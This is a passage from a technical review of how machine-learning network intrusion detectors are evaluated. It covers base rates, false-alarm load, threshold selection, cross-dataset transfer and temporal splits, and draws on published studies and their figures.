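Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this reasoning to a hypothetical site with a few dozen computers, where two of the 100,000 events logged each day are intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusions at the same false-positive rate, 58% of its alarms would still be real. But at a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, the site would get about 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of alarms would be real. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, not missed attacks, limit how useful a detector is.

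Axelsson then compared this requirement with published results. The anomaly detectors in one study had false-positive rates at least ten times too high. The best system in DARPA's evaluation came close to the requirement, but Axelsson suspected that the evaluation understated its false-alarm rate because the background traffic varied so little.

The argument's numbers are weaker than its logic. Axelsson called the base rate "subjective" and asked for measurements. The assumption that staff would tolerate at most about one false alarm for each real one came from research on power station and factory operators, because nobody had studied this experimentally in computer security. The argument also depends on what counts as one event, and Axelsson's choice of ten log records was a simplification.

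### Grouped alarms and floods

Analysts can group alerts by machine instead of investigating every flow separately. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an intruder who broke into a database server at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications in November 2021 and used it to scan other machines and guess passwords. This set off 1,101 alerts in a few hours, all but one of them about that server, while the average machine there had 0.14 alerts in four hours. Grouping the alerts by machine turns this attack into a single, very conspicuous incident.

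Whether grouping improves precision depends on how the false alarms cluster. In the example of one million flows, suppose all 99 true alarms belong to one campaign. If the 9,999 false alarms come from 50 machines, one incident in 51, or about 2%, is real. If each false alarm comes from a different machine, only one incident in 10,000 is real, a lower precision than before grouping.

Requiring several alarms before alerting anyone can help much more. Suppose a benign machine opens 20 flows in a minute, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm. The chance of five or more false alarms is about one in 700,000, while a flood attack would easily trigger five alarms. However, false alarms from one machine are rarely independent, because a program that triggers one tends to do the same thing again.

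Attacks also stop being rare during a flood. If 90% of flows belong to a DDoS attack, the detector with F = 0.01 has a precision of 99.9%. The base-rate argument applies most directly to quiet attacks, such as a break-in over a handful of connections, but it still matters for a DDoS detector between floods. If a network has one flood a month, that flood may produce so many true alarms that precision for the whole month looks excellent, even though staff dealt with false alarms on all the other days.

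### What analysts count as a false alarm

In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who handle alarms in security operations centres, the teams that monitor organisations' networks. They also interviewed 21 practitioners at seven centres. Fourteen survey respondents agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts from most intrusion detection systems overwhelming.

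The 99% in the title is one interviewee's estimate. Survey respondents' figures varied widely. One said 1 in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200. The sample was small and not random, and only two respondents reported using tools based on machine learning, so the study provides little evidence of how often the detectors in this literature would raise false alarms.

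Its more useful finding is that many "false positives" aren't errors by the tool. Interviewees distinguished false alarms from "benign triggers", in which a rule correctly matches something the organisation has decided to accept. For example, a tool may correctly report an outdated version of Java that a company knowingly keeps. An example of a false alarm came from a company whose system reported a database attack whenever it sold a "drop table", because those words are also a database command. A better detector could avoid that false alarm, but avoiding the Java alert would require information about the company's decision. Flow features don't contain such information, and testbeds involve few such decisions, so a false-positive rate from a testbed probably understates how many alarms staff would dismiss.

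Yang and colleagues measured alarm load directly. The supercomputing centre's monitoring tool, which uses human-written rules, produced 115.6 million alerts over 1,329 days. The team sorted the 14.4 million alerts from December 2020 to July 2022 by cause.

| Cause | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| Successful attack | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempt | 27.37% |
| Benign trigger | 48.91% |
| Unknown | 23.72% |

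The tool's precision is therefore about 0.01% if only successful attacks count, but at least 27% if failed attempts count too. Datasets such as CIC-IDS2017 label many failed attempts as attacks, so a detector with a perfect score on them could still raise thousands of alarms about harmless scans. An automatic system blocked the source of about 45% of the alerts, but this left nearly 14,000 a day for a team of nine. Fewer alerts wouldn't necessarily mean better protection, since 4 of the 11 successful attacks during the study could not be detected from network alerts.

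Another commercial operations centre had a similar imbalance. In *Ruling the Unruly*, Teuwen, Mulders and colleagues (2025) analysed about 30 million alerts from two of the centre's customers over 390 days, along with 42 confirmed incidents. There was about one incident for every 700,000 alerts, though a single incident can produce many alerts. The alert total also includes alerts from rules that the centre had switched off for being too noisy, so its analysts saw fewer alerts than this.

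### Restating a published result

Precision at a new base rate requires only the recall and false-positive rate, which anyone can calculate from a published confusion matrix. Alemayehu, Ghanem and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Hybrid Neural-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection*, did this for their own detector, which combines a small neural network with a short decision tree. On CIC-DDoS2019, it missed 17 of 21,547 attack examples and raised false alarms on 259 of 42,623 benign ones. Its accuracy was 99.57%, its recall 99.92% and its false-positive rate 0.61%. At a base rate of 0.1%, the formula gives:

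precision = 0.9992 × 0.001 / (0.9992 × 0.001 + 0.0061 × 0.999) ≈ 14%

The detector's precision would be 62% at a base rate of 1% and 90% at 5%. At 340 flows per second, the rate on the test network, it would raise about 7,400 false alarms an hour. A stricter threshold cut this to 313 an hour and raised precision at a base rate of 0.1% to 79%, while the share of missed attacks rose only from 0.08% to 0.11%. Grouping alarms by source would lower the load further, according to the paper.

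Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, advise against removing attacks from a test set to match the share of attacks in the field, because it makes the estimates less reliable. To reach a base rate of 0.1% with 42,623 benign examples, Alemayehu and colleagues could have kept only about 43 attacks, too few to measure recall well. Brabec and colleagues instead recommend using all the data to estimate both error rates, then plotting precision over a range of base rates. Removing benign flows from a test set is worse. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) points out that it makes precision look better than it will be in use.

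The formula can't correct a poor estimate of the false-positive rate. If a detector raises no alarm on *n* independent benign flows, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95% confidence). The Bot-IoT extract has only 477 benign flows, so even a detector that raises no alarm on any of them could still have a false-positive rate of 0.6%. At a base rate of one in 10,000, its precision would then be below 2%. Related flows increase the uncertainty because they provide less information than independent ones.

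Restating a result also assumes that only the base rate changes. If benign traffic is more varied in the field than on the testbed, the false-positive rate will probably be higher, and recall may change if the mix of attacks is different. The restated precision therefore applies to a particular network only if the detector's test error rates hold there.

### Why the threshold must come before the test

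Both error rates depend on the alarm threshold, and a threshold that maximises F1 on an attack-heavy test set can be useless where attacks are rare. Suppose 97% of test flows are attacks. A strict threshold gives a recall of 0.99 and a false-positive rate of 0.01, for an F1 of 0.995. A loose threshold gives a recall of 0.999 and a false-positive rate of 0.20, for an F1 of 0.996. Choosing by F1 would favour the loose threshold, even though it raises an alarm on one in five benign flows. If only one flow in 10,000 were an attack, about one in 2,000 of its alarms would be real.

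Researchers who choose the threshold after seeing the test labels also use information that an operator won't have. Alemayehu and colleagues chose theirs on separate validation data, under a limit on false alarms. With 20,000 benign validation examples and a limit of 1%, for instance, the threshold is just high enough that at most 200 of them raise an alarm. But even if new traffic follows the same distribution, chance alone will push the false-positive rate above 1% about half the time. Allowing only 176 false alarms on the validation data reduces this risk to 5%.

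Such a margin does not protect against data of a different kind. When Alemayehu and colleagues tested their neural network by itself on a different day of CIC-DDoS2019, its false-positive rate was 45.3%, despite the 1% limit. They attribute this mainly to a shuffled file that mixed attack and benign flows within the sequences the network reads, not to a change in the traffic. If they had used the test labels to set the threshold, they could have chosen one that met the limit and missed the problem.

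### Precision-recall curves and alarms per day

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall as the threshold varies, so an operator can see how many more false alarms would come with each gain in detection. Accuracy doesn't show this trade-off. However, the curve depends on the base rate, and Brabec and colleagues argue that it has little value unless researchers state the ratio of attacks to benign examples. To make the curve useful to an operator, researchers should recalculate it at the base rates expected in the field.

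A change in the share of traffic that is malicious can reverse a comparison between detectors. Suppose detector A has a recall of 0.99 and a false-positive rate of 0.01, while detector B has a recall of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.0001. A has the higher F1 score at CIC-IDS2017's attack share (0.97 against 0.89), but B's is much higher at a base rate of one in 10,000 (0.57 against 0.02).

An operator who doesn't know the base rate can still estimate the daily number of false alarms by multiplying the false-positive rate by the number of benign flows per day. The operations centre that Teuwen and colleagues studied monitors between 1 and 10 million connections a day across its customers. A false-positive rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 to 10,000 false alarms a day. If each took five minutes to check, even 1,000 would take 83 hours. To stay below 100 false alarms on the busiest days, the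 centre would need a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000, the same figure Axelsson reached for a much smaller site.

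## Tests on other networks

Researchers without access to a working network can still check whether a detector's error rates hold elsewhere by training it on one public dataset and testing it on another. Detectors that are nearly perfect on the dataset they were trained on usually do badly in these cross-dataset tests. How badly depends on the pair of datasets, the performance measure and how well the features match.

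### How a cross-dataset test works

Researchers first have to align the features, either by running the same flow tool on both sets of packet captures or by keeping only the columns the datasets share. Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection*, kept seven columns common to UNSW-NB15 and ToN-IoT, including duration, protocol, and the bytes and packets in each direction.

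The labels need aligning too. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) pairs UNSW-NB15 with CSE-CIC-IDS2018, which have practically no attack names in common. A model trained on one can't classify the attack types in the other, so it is tested only on whether it can tell attack flows from benign ones. Most cross-dataset studies also merge all attacks into one class.

The researchers then train a model on the source dataset, freeze it and run it on the target dataset. They must also freeze the alarm threshold and any scaling of the features. Suppose flows last up to 120 seconds in the source and up to 600 in the target, and the researchers scale durations from 0 to 1. A 60-second flow becomes 0.5 under the source's scale but 0.1 under the target's. Rescaling the target by its own range would therefore change the model's input for the same flow, and would use information about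 the new network. Finally, the researchers swap the datasets and repeat the test, because transfer may work in only one direction.

Some papers use the term "cross-dataset generalisation" for results that don't test transfer between datasets. *From Detection to Response* (2026) has a section on it that compares an accuracy of 99.84% on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 with 95.30% on UNSW-NB15. The researchers adjusted class weights and oversampling for the second dataset, so these seem to be two internal validations, one on each dataset.

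Hesford, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Expectations Versus Reality*, ran four existing detection systems on five datasets with their developers' standard settings. They had considered 15 systems but excluded 11, mostly because the code was missing or wouldn't run. Kitsune, which learns normal traffic with a group of small neural networks, had an F1 of 0.948 on one internet of things (IoT) dataset and 0.022 on CIC-IDS2017. Standard settings evidently don't suit every network. The study didn't test frozen models, though, since systems like Kitsune need to learn from some normal traffic in each dataset.

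The ranking in that study is also doubtful. A deep neural network came first, with a mean F1 of 0.854, but on every dataset its recall was 1 and its accuracy equalled its precision. A program that classified every flow as an attack would produce the same pattern. The published scores also imply that about 98% of the network's UNSW-NB15 test flows were labelled as attacks, compared with about 2% for HELAD, another of the four systems. Either the samples were very different or the "attack" and "benign" labels were swapped.

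### Transfer between the two Canadian datasets

Cantone and colleagues trained four classifiers to separate attacks from benign traffic in four datasets. Two were the Canadian institute's CIC-IDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The other two, LYCOS-IDS2017 and a new dataset called LycoS-Unicas-IDS2018, came from reprocessing the same packet captures with Rosay and colleagues' flow tool, so the four datasets cover only two networks. For the within-dataset scores, they used a random 80:20 split. For the cross-dataset scores, they trained on all of one year's data and tested on all of the other year's, always with flows from the same tool.

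The mean MCC was 94.63% within datasets and 29.35% across them, or 0.95 and 0.29 on the usual scale from −1 to 1. The cross-dataset mean includes one negative score as positive, and correcting the sign lowers it to 0.27.

| Classifier | Within datasets (mean) | Original flows, 2017 to 2018 | Original flows, 2018 to 2017 | Reprocessed flows, 2017 to 2018 | Reprocessed flows, 2018 to 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
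| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.817 | 0.326 | 0.393 | −0.153 | 0.604 |
| Decision tree | 0.989 | 0.308 | 0.355 | 0.086 | 0.012 |
| Random forest | 0.990 | 0.260 | 0.444 | 0.093 | 0.383 |
| XGBoost | 0.989 | 0.357 | 0.418 | 0.102 | 0.403 |

Most of the cross-dataset MCC scores are well above 0, the level of chance, so Cantone and colleagues are too harsh in describing the results as mostly no better than chance. XGBoost's AUROC was about 0.8 in three of the four transfers, so it still tended to give attacks higher scores than benign flows. Part of the problem was that the threshold suited only the old network.

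Correcting the flows lowered the mean MCC from 0.31 to 0.03 for models trained on the 2017 data and tested on the 2018 data, and from 0.40 to 0.35 in the other direction. Errors in the original flow records therefore can't be the main reason for poor transfer, although they mattered a great deal in Campos's tests on held-out campaigns.

These figures reflect a change of attacks as well as a change of network. The 2018 testbed used HOIC, a flooding tool absent from the 2017 data, which produced 29% of the attack flows in the reprocessed 2018 dataset. Hulk produced another 49%, so the overall score depends mostly on how a model handles these two tools. In the other direction, 36% of the attack flows in LYCOS-IDS2017 are port scans, which the 2018 data lack.

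The outcome also depends on how researchers prepare the data and train the model. Cantone and colleagues trained a random forest on CIC-IDS2017 and got an F1 of 0.26 when they tested it on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, while Campos got 0.78 with the same algorithm and datasets. Campos had removed most of the benign flows from the 2018 data, which raises precision, but this explains only part of the difference.

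### One attack at a time

Cantone and colleagues also trained models on one attack type plus benign traffic, with ten benign flows per attack flow, and tested them on the same attack in the other year. This removed the effect of unfamiliar attacks. They ran each experiment three times and reported the best result, which overstates the models' typical performance. Even so, for the seven attacks that transferred at all, only 40 of 112 combinations of classifier and datasets had an MCC above 0.5. For five others, including Slowhttptest and all the web attacks, no combination did.

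Detection of some attacks transferred in one direction only. Models that learned the LOIC flood, a DDoS attack, from the reprocessed 2018 data detected it almost perfectly in the 2017 data. In the other three transfers, nearly every model had an MCC close to 0. Cantone and colleagues suggest that one dataset contains only a special case of the attack. In the 2018 flood, the mean packet length is always 140.571429 bytes, while in 2017 it takes several values in three clusters.

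However, this explanation would predict the opposite result, since the models that transferred had trained on the less varied flood. The features probably explain more. Mean packet length was the most informative feature in the 2017 data, and a rule based on it would fail when the length changed. In the 2018 data, the most informative feature was the count of FIN flags, which takes one value in the 2018 flood and two in the 2017 flood. A rule based on that count could work in both years, though it may reflect how the tool closes connections more than how a flood works.

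The password-guessing attack on FTP servers shows the same one-way pattern. Models trained on CIC-IDS2017 detected it in the 2018 data, but those trained on the 2018 data had an MCC below 0.01 on the 2017 attack. Flood and colleagues found that the 2018 attack hit a closed port. Models trained on it had therefore probably learned to recognise refused connections. Slowloris looked similar in both years, and performance on it fell much less than on the other attacks (39% against an average of 84%).

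Cantone and colleagues also varied the number of features from 1 to 20. A single feature was enough for a mean MCC of 0.70 within datasets. In 11 of 16 transfers, the best result came from a model with three to five features, which they attribute to less overfitting. This is weak support for using fewer features, because they chose the best number using the target's labels, which an operator couldn't do. Averaged over all the numbers of features, the cross-dataset MCC was only 0.15, about half that with the full set.

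### Do benchmark rankings carry over?

Most of the evidence suggests that the best model on a benchmark won't also be the best elsewhere. If so, benchmark scores are unreliable for choosing between models, as well as for predicting how well they will perform on other networks. In Cantone and colleagues' tests, linear discriminant analysis, the simplest of the four methods, was the worst classifier within every dataset but had the best single transfer result, 0.604. It also had the worst, −0.153, and its transfer scores averaged about the same as the random forest's, so the results don't show that simple models transfer better.

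The decision tree and the random forest both had an MCC of 0.998 within the reprocessed 2018 data, but on the 2017 data they scored 0.012 and 0.383. When several models have near-perfect scores, we can infer little about what each has learned from the small differences between those scores.

Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, found an even clearer failure to generalize on industrial networks. They trained four models small enough to run on factory devices on Edge-IIoTset and tested them on two other datasets, Gotham 2025 and WUSTL-IIoT-2021. The table gives the models' F1 scores when each dataset keeps its natural share of attacks.

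| Model | Edge-IIoTset (internal) | Gotham 2025 | WUSTL-IIoT-2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.972 | 0.180 | 0.134 |
| Simple neural network | 0.972 | 0.253 | 0.104 |
| Convolutional network | 0.971 | 0.192 | 0.102 |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 0.971 | 0.275 | 0.093 |

The decision tree and the simple neural network disagreed on only 5 of 59,893 test examples from Edge-IIoTset, so no internal test could in practice have told them apart, but their scores on Gotham differed by 0.07. The recurrent network was the best model on Gotham and the worst on WUSTL-IIoT-2021, while the decision tree was the reverse. Hakim and colleagues also retrained the convolutional network from five random starting points. Its internal F1 hardly changed, but its F1 on a sample of Gotham had a standard deviation of 0.11 around a mean of 0.28.

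### Models that learn only normal traffic

A detector trained only on normal traffic can't learn the quirks of particular attack tools, so it might transfer better. Verkerken, D'hooge and colleagues tested this on the two Canadian datasets in *Towards Model Generalization for Intrusion Detection*. They trained four such models on 50,000 benign flows from one dataset, chose the settings using labelled flows from the same dataset, and tested the models on both datasets.

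Two of the models, principal component analysis (PCA) and an autoencoder, compress and reconstruct each flow, and flag those they reconstruct badly. An isolation forest flags flows that a few random splits can separate from the rest, and a one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the normal flows. The table gives AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

| Model | 2017, internal | 2017 to 2018 | 2018, internal | 2018 to 2017 |
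|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.937 | 0.666 | 0.849 | 0.634 |
| Isolation forest | 0.958 | 0.643 | 0.906 | 0.588 |
| Autoencoder | 0.978 | 0.643 | 0.920 | 0.575 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.971 | 0.641 | 0.942 | 0.774 |

The ranking changed here too. Among the models trained on the 2017 data, the autoencoder was the best on that data, but PCA, which had been the worst, did slightly better than it on the 2018 data. Only the one-class support vector machine trained on the 2018 data was the best on both that data and the 2017 data.

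Verkerken and colleagues report that accuracy fell by 25.63% on average, a relative drop from about 90% to 67%. Attacks made up about 73% of the test flows, so labelling every flow an attack would have been more accurate than the average transferred model. The one-class support vector machine trained on the 2018 data nearly did this, flagging 99.8% of the 2017 flows. Its scores still carried useful information about which flows were attacks (AUROC 0.774), but its threshold no longer worked.

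### Transfer between less similar networks

The University of Queensland's NetFlow conversions allow tests on networks that differ more. Layeghy and Portmann (2022), in *On Generalisability of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, used conversions of UNSW-NB15, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, ToN-IoT and Bot-IoT, all with the same 43 features. They drew a million flows from each, trained seven models with default settings and tested each model on all four datasets. When models were tested on a dataset they had not been trained on, F1 fell by an average of 56.28 percentage points for the four supervised models, which learn from labelled attacks, and 28.33 points for the three that learned only from benign traffic.

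Layeghy and Portmann conclude that unsupervised models generalise better than supervised ones, but this comparison isn't fair. The unsupervised models' scores had less room to fall, because their average F1 was only about 70% on the datasets they were trained on, compared with 88% for the supervised models. They were also tested on rebalanced data in which half the flows were attacks. Labelling every flow an attack would give an F1 of 67% on that data, while the transferred models averaged 42%.

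The most striking result was an asymmetry. An extra-trees model (a relative of the random forest) trained on UNSW-NB15 had an F1 of 94.8% on Bot-IoT, but only 4.9% when the datasets changed places. Much of this comes from the attack shares. If a share π of flows are attacks, a program that calls every flow an attack has a precision of π and a recall of 1, so

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

Labelling every record as an attack gives an F1 score of 99.8% on Bot-IoT, where 99.6% of the NetFlow records are attacks, but only 7.7% on UNSW-NB15, where 4.0% are. F1 scores on these two targets are therefore not comparable. The next table compares this baseline with the best result of any transferred supervised model in each of three studies. The attack shares for Hossain and colleagues are calculated from the published scores.

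| Study | Target | Attack share | F1 of "always attack" | Best transferred F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layeghy and Portmann | Bot-IoT | 99.6% | 0.998 | 0.948 |
| Layeghy and Portmann | ToN-IoT | 64.0% | 0.780 | 0.855 |
| Layeghy and Portmann | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 12.0% | 0.213 | 0.576 |
| Layeghy and Portmann | UNSW-NB15 | 4.0% | 0.077 | 0.096 |
| Hossain and colleagues | ToN-IoT | 78% | 0.876 | 0.875 |
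| Hossain and colleagues | UNSW-NB15 | 64% | 0.780 | 0.527 |
| Hakim and colleagues | Gotham 2025 | 10.6% | 0.192 | 0.275 |
| Hakim and colleagues | WUSTL-IIoT-2021 | 7.3% | 0.136 | 0.134 |

The best model beats this trivial program by more than 0.02 in only three of the eight rows. Two are ToN-IoT and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 in Layeghy and Portmann's study, and the third is Gotham 2025, where the best F1 is only 0.275. Even the 0.855 on ToN-IoT needs careful interpretation, because three quite different models trained on Bot-IoT had exactly that score. They also tied at 22.32% on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and 4.90% on UNSW-NB15, so they had probably learned nearly the same rule.

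Layeghy and Portmann looked for such rules with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction. When they trained the extra-trees model on Bot-IoT and tested it on ToN-IoT, only the maximum time-to-live value had any influence. This feature is probably a shortcut, as it was in UNSW-NB15. A rule based on it can transfer when two testbeds happen to be configured alike, and three of these four datasets came from the same university.

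Hossain and colleagues' results also need to be compared with the trivial program's. Their random forest was 95.1% accurate within UNSW-NB15 and 99.8% within ToN-IoT, but only 38.1% and 39.5% when trained on one dataset and tested on the other. Logistic regression trained on UNSW-NB15 was 77.8% accurate on ToN-IoT, but its precision and recall imply that it flagged practically every flow.

### Is it the network or the data format?

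A model that has learned something about attacks may still score poorly on another dataset because its inputs mean something different there. In *Cross-datasets evaluation of machine learning models for intrusion detection systems*, Al-Riyami, Lisitsa and Coenen found an example in NSL-KDD and gureKDD, a dataset built to the same specification. One feature names the service that a connection uses. gureKDD uses "http" for all web traffic, while NSL-KDD has four names for it, depending on the port. After the researchers made the names match, the F1 of a random forest trained on NSL-KDD and tested on gureKDD rose from 0.30 to 0.99. When they trained on gureKDD and tested on NSL-KDD, it rose from 0.04 to 0.93.

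The renaming may not explain all of the improvement, since the accuracies and F1 scores imply that the share of attacks in the gureKDD data also changed, from less than 4% in the earlier test to about 59% in the later one. Still, mismatched names can clearly have a large effect, and a reader of a cross-dataset study can't assume that columns with the same name contain the same thing.

The 2026 studies are open to this objection. Hossain and colleagues' random forest did worse than guessing. According to the published scores, it flagged 38% of attacks but 62% of benign flows in ToN-IoT, and 53% of attacks but 84% of benign flows in UNSW-NB15. If the patterns it had learned simply didn't transfer, it should have flagged both at similar rates. The reversal could be due to traffic that behaves differently or to features that don't match between datasets. For instance, the researchers converted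 names such as "tcp" into numbers, and if each dataset had its own numbering, the same number would stand for different protocols. They also used all available features when training and testing on the same dataset but only seven when testing across datasets, so the missing features may explain some of the drop in performance.

Hakim and colleagues trained on data describing single packets, while WUSTL-IIoT-2021 describes whole flows and has no TCP flags. They filled the missing flags with zeros. Poor results on that dataset are therefore weak evidence about the network itself. Gotham is a better test because it also consists of packets and has the flags.

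The poor results there probably come from a shortcut. To stop the models from memorising port numbers, Hakim and colleagues had replaced them with four broad categories, but the models relied on the categories instead. The decision tree's most influential feature was the absence of a destination port, which applies to 40.5% of attack records in Edge-IIoTset but only 0.42% in Gotham. Removing ports altogether doesn't solve the problem either. Hakim and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Bilal and colleagues, who left out ports and addresses and still saw macro-F1 fall by up to 30 points between industrial datasets.

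Mismatched formats matter least for the Canadian pair, since the same program produced both sets of flows. The two testbeds also share a maker and most of their attack tools, so a good result would show little about other networks. The poor results are more informative, because a model that struggles on such a similar network is unlikely to do better at an unrelated company, unless that company's attacks happen to be easier to detect.

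The same label can mean different things in different datasets. Catillo, Pecchia and Villano (2023), in *Machine Learning on Public Intrusion Datasets*, report that the denial-of-service attacks in CIC-IDS2017 and four other public captures were mostly ineffective against well-configured web servers. An attack labelled "denial of service" may therefore cripple a server in one dataset and barely affect it in another. Catillo and colleagues also cite their own 2022 transfer tests of models trained on CIC-IDS2017, among others, as evidence that what a model learns about one attack is hard to transfer even to similar attacks, but they give no figures.

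### New attacks or new background traffic?

A cross-dataset test changes the benign traffic and the attacks together, so a low score could come from either change or both. Zaro separates the two by leaving attack types out of training while keeping the network the same. XeNIDS, a framework that Apruzzese, Pajola and Conti published in 2022, mixes benign and attack traffic from several datasets in ten ways.

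According to Layeghy and Portmann, the XeNIDS setup for generalisation takes the benign traffic for training and testing from the same network, but the attacks from different ones. Detection still dropped considerably, which suggests that detectors struggle with new attack traffic even when the benign traffic is familiar.

But if all the benign flows in this design come from one network and all the attacks from others, a detector can learn to flag anything foreign, as happened with the mixed time-to-live values in the DARPA data. That would raise the detection rate, so the drop is more convincing than a high rate would have been. To test how a detector copes with unfamiliar benign traffic, researchers need to keep the attacks the same and change the benign traffic.

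### Does a detector need to work everywhere?

A company that trains a detector on its own traffic does not need it to work on other networks, so a failed transfer from one testbed to another is not a reason for that company to reject machine learning. Transfer does matter to a vendor who sells the same trained model to many customers, and to anyone who downloads a model trained on a public dataset.

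But local training also weakens the case for benchmarks. If every operator has to retrain, a score on CIC-IDS2017 is useful only for choosing an algorithm, and Layeghy and Portmann's internal results suggest that it is a poor guide even for that. Their feed-forward neural network was the best supervised model on ToN-IoT, with an F1 of 94% against 76% to 78% for the others, but the worst on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, with 46% against 85% to 95%. These models had default settings, and tuning might have narrowed the gaps.

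Getting labels is harder. A testbed's owner knows when each attack ran, but a company has to find the attacks on its network before it can label them, and it may have recorded very few. This makes methods that need few or no local labels attractive.

### Pooling, adaptation and a few local labels

The simplest remedy is to train on several datasets pooled together, so that a model can't rely on the quirks of a single testbed. Organisations that don't want to share traffic can use federated learning, in which each trains a model on its own data and shares only its parameters. Cantone and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Sarhan and colleagues that compared these options on the NetFlow versions of UNSW-NB15 and Bot-IoT.

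| Training data | Tested on | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 only | Bot-IoT | 87.9% |
| Bot-IoT only | UNSW-NB15 | 9.4% |
| Both, merged | Both | 95.6% |
| Both, federated | Both | 91.1% |

The pooled models scored well, but they had already trained on traffic from both networks. The last two rows are therefore internal validations of a larger dataset, and the first two are external validations. Cantone and colleagues reviewed three federated studies and found that none had tested the final model on a dataset left out of training. They propose training on several datasets and testing on another.

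Domain adaptation aims to make traffic from two computer networks look alike to a model. In one common version, a neural network learns to represent flows in a way that separates attacks from benign traffic but prevents a second neural network from identifying which dataset a flow came from. Hakim and colleagues cite work by Singla and colleagues, who used this approach to reach good performance with a small fraction of the labelled target data otherwise required. In Flood's reproduction of that work, however, cleaning the data removed most of the advantage over an ordinary neural network. Because the method uses data from the target network, a good result shows that it can adapt to that network, not that the model will work on a third one.

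Hakim and colleagues measured how much a few local labels help. They split a sample of Gotham in half, gave each model 1% to 25% of the labelled records in one half, and tested it on the other half. They retrained the decision tree on its original data plus the new records, but continued training the neural networks on the new records alone.

| Model | F1 without local labels | Best F1 with local labels | Labels used for the best result |
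|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.170 | 0.638 | 14,805 |
| Recurrent network | about 0.28 | 0.585 | 2,961 |
| Simple neural network | 0.264 | 0.289 | 14,805 |
| Convolutional network | about 0.19 | No improvement | – |

More labels didn't always help. The recurrent network's F1 fell back to 0.429 with 14,805 labels. Even the best result is far below the 0.97 that all four models reached on Edge-IIoTset.

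Nearly 15,000 labelled records is also a lot to ask of an operator, although a single flood could supply many of them. Both halves came from the same capture, so related packets may be in both. The researchers didn't test the adapted models on WUSTL-IIoT-2021 or report how well a model trained only on the local labels would have done. If it had done just as well, the original training on Edge-IIoTset would have contributed nothing.

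## Tests on later traffic and new kinds of attack

Even a detector used only on the network it was trained on has to work on traffic that arrives after training. Researchers still use CIC-IDS2017, which contains five days of traffic from July 2017. A dataset can become outdated in three ways, and each has to be measured separately.

| What changes | Likely result | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
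| Normal traffic | More false alarms | False-positive rate on later benign traffic |
| Known attacks | More missed attacks | Recall on later campaigns of a known type |
| The range of attacks | More missed attacks | Recall on attack types absent from training |

*Data-Driven Network Intrusion Detection* (2020) describes 13 years of traffic on a link between Japan and the United States, where unencrypted web traffic (HTTP) fell sharply at the end of 2017. The fall on this one link may have a local cause, but web traffic has changed elsewhere too. Browsers now send much of it over QUIC, which became an internet standard in 2021. QUIC runs over UDP, so a web visit that would have produced a flow with SYN and FIN flags in 2017 may now produce one with no TCP flags.

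Floods of web requests have also changed. In August 2023, attackers began using HTTP/2 Rapid Reset, in which a machine repeatedly sends a request and immediately cancels it, many times over one connection. A detector that learned to recognise flows from the Hulk tool in CIC-IDS2017 might miss this attack, because Hulk opened many connections, whereas Rapid Reset can produce a few very busy ones.

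Other attacks use methods that don't appear in CIC-IDS2017. In February 2018, attackers flooded GitHub with 1.35 terabits per second by sending small forged requests to misconfigured memcached servers, which sent huge replies to GitHub. The unfamiliar method is a bigger problem for a flow-based detector than the attack's size, because more machines may just produce more flows of the same kind. Whether an attack is new or a changed version of an old one is a matter of judgement, and Rapid Reset could count as either.

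### Three ways to cut a dataset by time

Suppose a recording lasts ten days, with benign traffic throughout, password guessing on day 2 and botnet traffic on day 9. Researchers can divide it by time in three ways.

- **Within each class.** The earliest 60% of each class goes to training and the latest 40% to testing. The detector trains on the start of both attacks and is tested on their ends.
- **Across the whole dataset.** Days 1 to 6 go to training and days 7 to 10 to testing. The detector meets botnet traffic for the first time in the test.
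- **With a rolling start.** The detector trains on days 1 to 3 and is tested on day 4, then trains on days 1 to 4 and is tested on day 5, and so on.

The within-class cut isn't a temporal validation as defined earlier, because some training data are later than some test data. In the example, the training data include botnet flows from day 9, and the test data include password guessing from day 2. The cut also puts flows from every campaign in both the training and test sets, so it removes little of the leakage that campaign-level holdout is meant to prevent.

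Splitting the dataset at a single point in time gives only one score, which depends heavily on which attacks come after the split. Moving the split forward and testing again partly solves this, though Campos notes that researchers haven't agreed on the best way to validate models on data that are correlated over time. If researchers retrain the model before each test, they measure how well a regularly updated detector works. To measure ageing instead, they would keep the first model and test it on each later day.

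Even when the flows are in the right order, later information can leak into the features. El Mahdaouy and colleagues recommend scaling features with statistics from past data only, and delaying running averages so that a flow doesn't influence its own features. Neural networks that read a sequence of flows in both directions use later flows to classify earlier ones, so they only suit analysis after the fact.

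### Rules from malware research

Researchers who classify apps as malicious or harmless had the same problem. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, argued that F1 scores of up to 0.99 for Android malware were inflated by unrealistic tests. They set three rules:

1. Every training app must be older than every test app.
2. The malicious and harmless apps in each test period must come from that same period.
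3. The share of malware in the test must be realistic.

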